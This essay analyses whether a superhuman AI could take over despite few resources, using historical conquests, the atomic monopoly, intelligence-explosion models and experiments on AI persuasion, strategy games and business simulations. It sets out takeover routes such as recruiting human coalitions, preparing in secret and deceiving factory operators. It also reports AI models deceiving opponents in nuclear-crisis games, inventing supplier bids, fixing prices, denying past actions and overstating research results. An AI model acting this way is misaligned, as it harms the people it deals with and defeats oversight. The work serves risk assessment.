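People who expect AI to overcome a shortage of resources often point to the Spanish conquests in the Americas. In 1519 Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. By 1521 he had captured Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's men ambushed and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of some forty thousand nearby. They collected a huge ransom, executed Atahualpa in 1533 and took the city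 of Cuzco the same year, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) adds the case of the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Between 1510 and 1515, he took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean, though he usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argues that a modest lead in technology, together with experience and cunning, can let a small force take over a vastly larger region. If so, an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Kokotajlo also warns that he is not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI.

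The most serious objection is that disease helped the Spanish. Smallpox killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlán before the city fell, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight as Spanish weapons and strategy in explaining Cortés's victory. Smallpox probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, malaria hindered Europeans until they had quinine to treat it, and they did not conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century.

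Kokotajlo has replied that if the Spanish were outnumbered ten thousand to one, a disease that killed nine tenths of their opponents would still leave them outnumbered a thousand to one. This assumes that a society's strength falls roughly in proportion to its population. It could easily fall much further, because the deaths of rulers and commanders leave the survivors without anyone to organise them, and the sick can't bring in the harvest.

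Albuquerque's campaigns are a better answer, since disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia. But the Portuguese wanted ports and control of trade, a much smaller aim than ruling the people inland. They also failed to take Aden in 1513, which would have given them control of the entrance to the Red Sea.

The other objection is that the Spanish had far more people on their side than the figures include. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés. In Grace's reading-group discussion of decisive strategic advantage, one participant pointed out that these allies joined because they wrongly expected to keep a privileged position afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would also have local help, and that its takeover might look like a world war between groups of humans in which the AI advises one group and somehow ends up in charge.

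This reply is convincing about method, but it also means the conquests don't show that a small group can defeat a far larger one alone. Six hundred men defeated an empire of millions by joining a very large coalition and holding it together, and they took most of the gains. An AI that followed their example would need both the skill to recruit people and people who wanted to be recruited.

The Spanish also had help from outside. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, but Cortés defeated Narváez and took over most of his soldiers. The Aztecs could not attack the ports and workshops that supplied these men. An AI running on its opponents' computers would lack that protection.

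Famous conquests also make such attempts seem more likely to succeed than they were. In 1528 Narváez led about three hundred men into the interior of Florida with much the same technology as Cortés, and only four survived. Florida had no empire whose ruler they could capture and no large alliance they could join.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had the world's largest economy, so it had both a technological lead and superior resources. It still did not control the Soviet Union. The Soviet government rejected an American proposal for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for nearly a year.

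One reason was that building an arsenal takes time, even after the weapon has been invented. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and it would have had to fly them past Soviet defences. In the discussion that Grace led, one participant argued that the country could still have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities early and building more bombs while its enemy was still recovering. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe.

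American leaders also never tried to use the bomb to conquer the world, so the case doesn't show that they would have failed. They had moral objections and a great deal to lose. Another participant suggested that an AI without such concerns might accept an even chance of destruction for an even chance of controlling the future. Grace pointed out that even if the United States had come to dominate the world, no small group within it could easily have taken control. The bomb's designers, for example, did not control the factories that made it or the aircraft that carried it.

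The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a powerful invention does not automatically bring control, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. It also shows that the number of weapons can matter as much as their power. An AI with one new weapon would have to consider what its opponents could still do after the weapon was used.

### Rates of takeover in history

A good historical estimate would count every attempt by a smaller but more skilled side to take control, including the failures. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looks more broadly for patterns in the effects of new species, governments and corporations, inventions and existing AI systems. These groups suggest that superhuman AI would control 5 to 60 per cent of the resources now available to humans, depending on how the groups are combined. The averages range from about 16 to 26 per cent.

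These figures estimate a share of resources, which an AI could gain with human consent. They also depend heavily on method. For newly intelligent species, one way of averaging gives a share of 6 per cent, while another gives 0.014 per cent. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and recommends it only as a starting point. The examples include no count of conquests, so they provide little evidence about how often greater skill overcomes armed resistance.

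### What chess leaves out

Unlike chess players, people defending themselves against an AI could change the rules. After Germany began forging British banknotes in the Second World War, the Bank of England withdrew every note worth more than £5. A government could similarly cancel stolen money or disconnect a network. An attacker would also have more freedom than a chess player. Pizarro, for example, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at a meeting.

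Both players in a chess game can see the whole board and know that they are playing. In a real conflict, an AI might prepare in secret, but hidden information can also favour the defenders, since the AI may not know which of its actions people are watching. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes researchers on AI control, who expect an untrustworthy system to know little about their precautions and have few chances to practise against them. Leela's opponents, by contrast, could lose dozens of games and then try again. Xiong said that practising against the version without a queen had helped.

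Chess players also can't invent new pieces. In a war, new technology would favour the side that was better at research, provided it could build what it designed. Because designs have to be built, factories would be worth more in a long war than an extra rook is in chess. Some video games do include production. One of titotal's readers observed that strategy games often give computer opponents far more resources at higher difficulty levels, and that good human players still beat them. However, those opponents tend to be predictable, and players can learn their habits over many games.

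Leela has to wait for its opponent to move, even if this takes twenty minutes, but an AI at war would not have to wait. The 600 points that people gain from slow games would help them only if they could make the AI wait, for example by cutting its connections.

The handicaps in chess odds games are also far smaller than the one an AI might face. Without a rook, Leela still has 34 of its 39 points of material. An AI that people caught early might have no territory, army or power station of its own, and titotal notes that intelligence is little help against a missile heading for the building that houses the AI's servers.

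The value of an advantage also depends on how well its owner can use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, but only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake. People who expect AI to win often think humans are more like the eight-year-old, because the real world allows so many more moves than chess. That seems too pessimistic for blockades, strikes and conventional war, where people have centuries of experience, but more plausible for fighting an opponent that can copy itself across computer networks, which nobody has ever had to do.

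## How quickly a technological lead could grow

A technological lead, unlike a chess handicap, can keep growing after a conflict begins. The faster it grows, the larger the gap humans might face and the less time they would have to notice it. People who expect a sudden and enormous gap usually think AI will take over the work of improving AI.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good thought there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how someone might use AI to dominate the world, Yudkowsky later predicted that this could take days or even hours.

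The essay explains that such estimates date from a time when Yudkowsky and others expected AI to be a hand-written program, something like an old chess engine, that could improve itself without lengthy training. Today's language models need long and costly training. If AI keeps developing this way, the essay predicts that going from human level to far above it will take months or years.

Good's conclusion also depends on AI adding research effort faster than discoveries get harder to make. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better machines need not cause an explosion if discoveries keep getting harder. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

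Suppose each doubling of all the research effort spent so far yields *r* doublings of software efficiency, meaning the amount of work that software gets out of a given quantity of computing power. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that the number of computers stays the same. Then:

1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the same computers can do twice as much research in a day.
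3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so after a first doubling in 12 months, the next three would take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so after the same first doubling, the next two would take 24 and 48 months.

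Taken literally, an *r* of 2 would produce infinitely many doublings in under three and a half years. Genewein and colleagues note that friction in real systems usually slows such growth long before then, producing an S-curve. Much of the disagreement is about how far AI would advance before growth slowed.

### How strong the feedback is

The research organisation Forethought has tried to estimate this. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate an AI company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 AIs of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster immediately, with a median of 8. After that, *r* determines whether progress speeds up further. They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In the model, *r* falls as the software approaches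 its maximum efficiency. They put that maximum at between a million and ten million billion times the software's efficiency when the AIs took over the research.

In about 60 per cent of their simulations, the AIs make more than three years' worth of progress in under a year. In about 20 per cent they make more than ten years' worth. For comparison, three years of progress separated GPT-2, an early language model, from the first version of ChatGPT.

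At the median *r* of 1.2, however, the acceleration is mild. By the simple rule above, efficiency has to double six times before the doubling time falls by half. Much of the speed-up therefore comes from the initial jump, which Davidson and Houlden estimate partly from surveys of AI researchers and partly from their own judgement of what the AIs could speed up. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They also assume that the company never pauses to understand what its AIs are doing, check that they are safe or get legal advice, although pausing would slow progress somewhat and give some warning.

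Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the research. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort that comes from a small gain in AI capability; and
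- the gain in capability that comes from a small proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency.

The return to research is estimated at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. If capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale, the third number is about 6.5. The second number therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

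The observed productivity gain seems to be lower, at about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive.

Small changes to these inputs can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. That would lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would exceed. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would give only about 4 per cent per point. Both surveys came with strong warnings about how to interpret them (METR, 2026).

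The two models are compatible. Davidson and Houlden start from a company that has already automated its research, while Cunningham and colleagues take their measurements from a period when research was only partly automated. The feedback could be too weak today but become strong enough later, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. In a summary for METR, two of them write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

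### What could hold the feedback back

AIs doing research would need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only about 10 per cent to the final training of released models. If a million such AIs were added without more computers, they might spend much of their time waiting for results.

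Davidson and Houlden assume that better thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested how far this is true in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their economic model produced conflicting results.

Some improvements also work only in very large training runs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. AIs without extra chips might therefore design excellent methods they could not use. However, researchers may have found methods suited to large computers because they expected to have large computers. AIs that expected no new chips might look for methods that work with the chips they had.

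Better data seems to have improved AI training more than better model design has. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. AIs could also filter and write training data, so the feedback loop of AIs improving AI could continue, but real-world data could be harder for them to produce.

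Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the step that AI hasn't improved. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. Better robots reach higher, so each new generation might bring a burst of progress followed by a lull.

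### What a six-month lead is worth

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer six months ahead has about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as much effective compute as its rival. A six-month lead would give a much larger advantage during an intelligence explosion.

| Pace of AI progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Value of a six-month lead |
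|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 10 times | About 3 times |
| Three years' progress in one | 1,000 times | About 30 times |
| Ten years' progress in one | 10 billion times | 100,000 times |

A threefold lead is modest. If capability rises with effective compute as Cunningham and colleagues assume, such a lead amounts to seven to eight points on the Epoch index, or nearly half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has a clear advantage over 3.7 Sonnet, but someone using 3.7 Sonnet is far from helpless.

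The effect of a larger lead on ability is much harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough guess that a millionfold increase in effective compute might turn 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million that think 120 times as fast and are individually far more capable. The previous year's AI tools might be of little use against them.

The pace of progress matters to the argument that humans would have AI tools of their own. If people distrusted the newest system, they would have to rely on an older one. A tool six months out of date would still be useful at the recent pace, but might be obsolete at ten times that pace. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that in a slow takeoff several projects would probably advance together and leak secrets to one another, which would give humans more than one advanced system to turn to. The other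 systems would help only if they didn't share the distrusted system's aims.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that developers would agree on shared limits.

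*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the losses OpenAI measured on part of its own code for 13 models since GPT-3.5. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast.

Either a feedback loop or a delayed improvement would produce a curve like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* gives this account some support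 by quoting OpenAI's president, who describes GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort. If gw is right, the sharp fall should level off once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) stresses this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own curve. Scores on finished models do reflect that learning. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the Epoch index, found that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

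The blogger nostalgebraist breaks this trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first change, so nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. A method that spreads between companies would speed up each company's progress once, whereas a strong feedback loop should keep accelerating it. However, the data on individual companies are sparse, and one year is too short to distinguish the two explanations with confidence.

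Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the human method. This is a single hard task, and most AI research is more routine, but a self-sustaining explosion would require inventing new methods.

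AI seems to be better at choosing between research options than at thinking of new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI already speeds up the company's work but can't yet design its own successor. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *When AI builds itself* also compared human and AI decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

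AI has gone much further in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI-built proof that a solution to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

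These results make it very hard to argue that AI can only imitate what people already know. They are weaker evidence about how fast AI can improve itself. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, but an AI that proposes a better way to train large models may have to wait weeks and spend millions of dollars to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term, with very rapid progress in software, mathematics and other easily checked work, and slower progress elsewhere.

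Forecasts of fully automated AI research still differ. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without help. A simple model by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes* predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. In August 2025 METR asked a panel how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among skilled forecasters.

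### From research to working technology

A lead in research becomes a threat when someone can use the results, and with codes and computers this can happen almost immediately. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

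Halving the strength of a key, measured in bits, makes it far easier to break. A key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and one with 64 bits takes about 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody had put HAWK into service, so the attack did no damage. If HAWK had protected banks or armies, the finished mathematics would have given an attacker most of what they needed to cause harm. Many flaws in ordinary software are similar, in that an attacker who understands the flaw already has most of what they need to exploit it.

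Most weapons need much more than a finished design. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that a new weapon may take large amounts of power and many physical experiments to develop, may be hard to combine with existing forces, and may fail outside the laboratory. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up the effects of drugs and biological agents on living things. If a side effect takes a year to appear, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait a year to see it.

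An AI could reduce the waiting by simulating experiments and choosing better ones, but Genewein and colleagues describe a limit to this. They use AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns as well as possible across every task a computer could represent. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows that any mind can learn only so much from a given set of observations. A superintelligence could manage with far fewer experiments than people need, but if the existing data fit two theories equally well, it would still have to run an experiment to find out which was right.

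Some calculations would also take too long on any computer. The attack on HAWK worked because the scheme contained a shortcut, and not every problem has one. Genewein and colleagues add that even AI far beyond human level might be unable to cure ageing, copy a human brain into a computer or restore the climate. These limits would not protect humans from a superintelligence that needed only ordinary weapons to defeat them.

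*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that the first dangerous technologies would probably be those people already expect within the next 20 to 50 years, because those are the easiest to reach. Its example is H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. This reasonably answers the claim that humans could not imagine what would defeat them, at least for the early stages of an AI's lead. But knowing about a weapon in advance doesn't always help, as there was still no good defence against the atomic bomb when it was built.

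### How fast automated industry could expand

An AI would need factories to make weapons, robots or chips in large numbers, and factories take time to build even with perfect plans. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computers and data, which make AI more capable. They leave this loop out of their main calculation partly because it is slower than the software feedback loop.

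The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, which shows how fast a favoured industry can grow. But the builders of this capacity can buy steel, generators and skilled labour from a much larger economy. An industry that had to make everything for itself would probably grow more slowly at first.

Suppose an AI controlled automated factories with a hundredth of the capacity of existing industry. If the AI's capacity doubled every year while existing industry stayed the same size, it would catch up in between six and seven years. If its capacity doubled every seven months, as AI computing capacity does now, it would catch up in just under four years. If it could match the algae that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which double in less than a day, it would catch up in less than a week. Estimates of how quickly AI could overtake human industry therefore depend heavily on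 whether it could build machines that copied themselves as cells do.

Without such machines, a year that brought ten years' worth of AI progress would not also bring ten years' worth of new power stations and mines. During that year, an AI might be far ahead in design while people still owned nearly all the factories. New factories would be large, slow to build and visible from the air. An AI that wanted to act quickly would therefore have good reason to use factories that people already ran, or to act through computers, where its lead would matter soonest.

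## How well current AI systems do against opponents who respond

An AI that wanted to use existing factories would have to persuade, outbargain or deceive the people who run them. People can adapt, whereas a theorem stays the same however often an AI tries to prove it. A bank that loses money to a trick changes its procedures, and a general who learns of a plan moves the troops. An AI could therefore be far better than people at mathematics and software and still do badly against people who notice what it is doing.

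Few experiments test this directly. In most of them, either the humans have little reason to resist or the opponents are other AIs.

### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model seemed to matter less. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

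Those experiments left open how AI compares with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

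| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their results did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

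The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much opinions changed. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the false ones were about as persuasive.

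So the AI did not need a deeper understanding of people to win, and the experiment gives little evidence that it had one. As in odds chess, people do much better when they can slow the machine down. A factory manager who insisted on a short phone call, or slept on every decision, might remove much of the AI's advantage, but people would have to know to do this.

In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, though people who give pennies to a children's charity are barely acting against their own interests.

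The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

Nobody in these conversations argued the other side or had been told to resist persuasion, as a guard or a bank's fraud team would be. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might not be more persuasive than someone the listener knows and trusts.

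### Diplomacy and simulated nuclear crises

In Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, seven players negotiate in private and often betray one another. In 2022 Meta's AI system CICERO played 40 anonymous online games against people, scoring more than twice the human average and ranking in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

CICERO's good results may owe more to its choice of moves than to its skill at negotiating. In about two dozen further games, reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024), it consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that earlier programs had already reached a superhuman level in versions of Diplomacy without communication.

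Payne's own experiment put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each side announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do before seeing the other's choice. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models used this freedom to deceive, signalling peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and they reasoned about what their opponents would believe. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. But the ranking depended on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won every open-ended game against another model but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. A good strategist should be able to cope with a deadline, so a swing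 this large suggests that their skill was fragile, even though each model played only a few games of each type.

Threats also led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. An AI that wanted to take control without a war would need its threats to work. However, the threats may have failed because the other side was also an AI that would not back down. Human leaders might have given in more often or struck first, but the simulation had no human players. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive and could not properly account for differences between opponents. Those models are now old, so the comparison needs repeating.

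### Running a business

Business tests last longer and let the AI make its own plans. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by the company Andon Labs, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. In a competitive version, several agents run machines in the same place and can email one another.

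In August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a vending simulation set on a busy San Francisco street. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) calls this a record and reports that the model invented bids from suppliers.

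Other Claude models have used similar tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In an earlier contest reported by Futurism, Claude sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Such behaviour had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8 before it returned in Fable 5, so the tactics depend on how developers train each model as well as on how capable it is.

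These agents can pursue a goal for a simulated year while dealing with rivals, which is much closer to what a takeover would require than answering an exam question. But the simulation has no competition authority, police or journalists. In real life, a business that lies to its suppliers may lose them, and managers who fix prices can go to prison. Agents could also score much higher on these tests. Andon Labs once calculated that a good strategy in the version without competitors would make about $63,000 in a year.

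AI has had more trouble with human customers in real shops. In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, staff at Anthropic talked an earlier Claude model into giving them many discounts, and the shop lost money. By August of that year, AI agents were choosing the stock, prices and suppliers for seven real vending machines, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents still relied on people for the physical work and could pay the company's staff to refill the machines.

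### Forecasting

Anyone planning against other people has to predict what they will do, and researchers have good data on how well human experts make such predictions. Forecasting is not itself a contest with an opponent, because an election doesn't change when someone privately predicts its result.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments on events that have not happened yet. Many earlier claims that AI had matched the best forecasters relied instead on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cautions against trusting those results because a model may have seen the answers in training or found them while searching.

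In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters competed with the ten best of 173 AI bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and compared the two. A negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, −0.26 that summer. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

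ForecastBench, a separate test, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Earlier in the year, the institute had expected this in November. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says they are now close.

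ForecastBench's comparison has a weakness that the Metaculus tournaments avoid, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical method to compare them with newer AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

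AI systems may also mostly repeat market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) looked at ForecastBench questions for which forecasters could see the price on a prediction market. After allowing for the number of forecasters (527), it found that none had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't either, so this weakness is not specific to AI. But a strategist who wants to surprise people has to see something they have missed, and a system that follows the market can't do that.

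AI has reached the level of human experts but not yet clearly passed it, and there are two plausible explanations. AI may be on its way to surpassing the experts, as it was during its short time at their level in chess and Go. Or people and AI may both be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, as Barak and Edelman expect. Two seasons of near-equal scores are too few to tell which is right. If the bots still only matched the professionals after several more generations of AI, that would be good evidence for a limit.

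Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, which are harder. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them among the remaining challenges, giving examples such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. To choose between two plans, an AI would need to predict how people would react to each one, but people would react only to the plan it chose, so there might never be a way to check the other forecast.

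### Unfamiliar and open-ended work

An AI in a conflict would meet situations that its training had not covered. ARC-AGI-3 tests something like this with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

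We can therefore no longer assume that an unfamiliar situation would leave an AI helpless. But the games aren't designed to stop the player from learning their rules, whereas an army changes its codes and sets traps.

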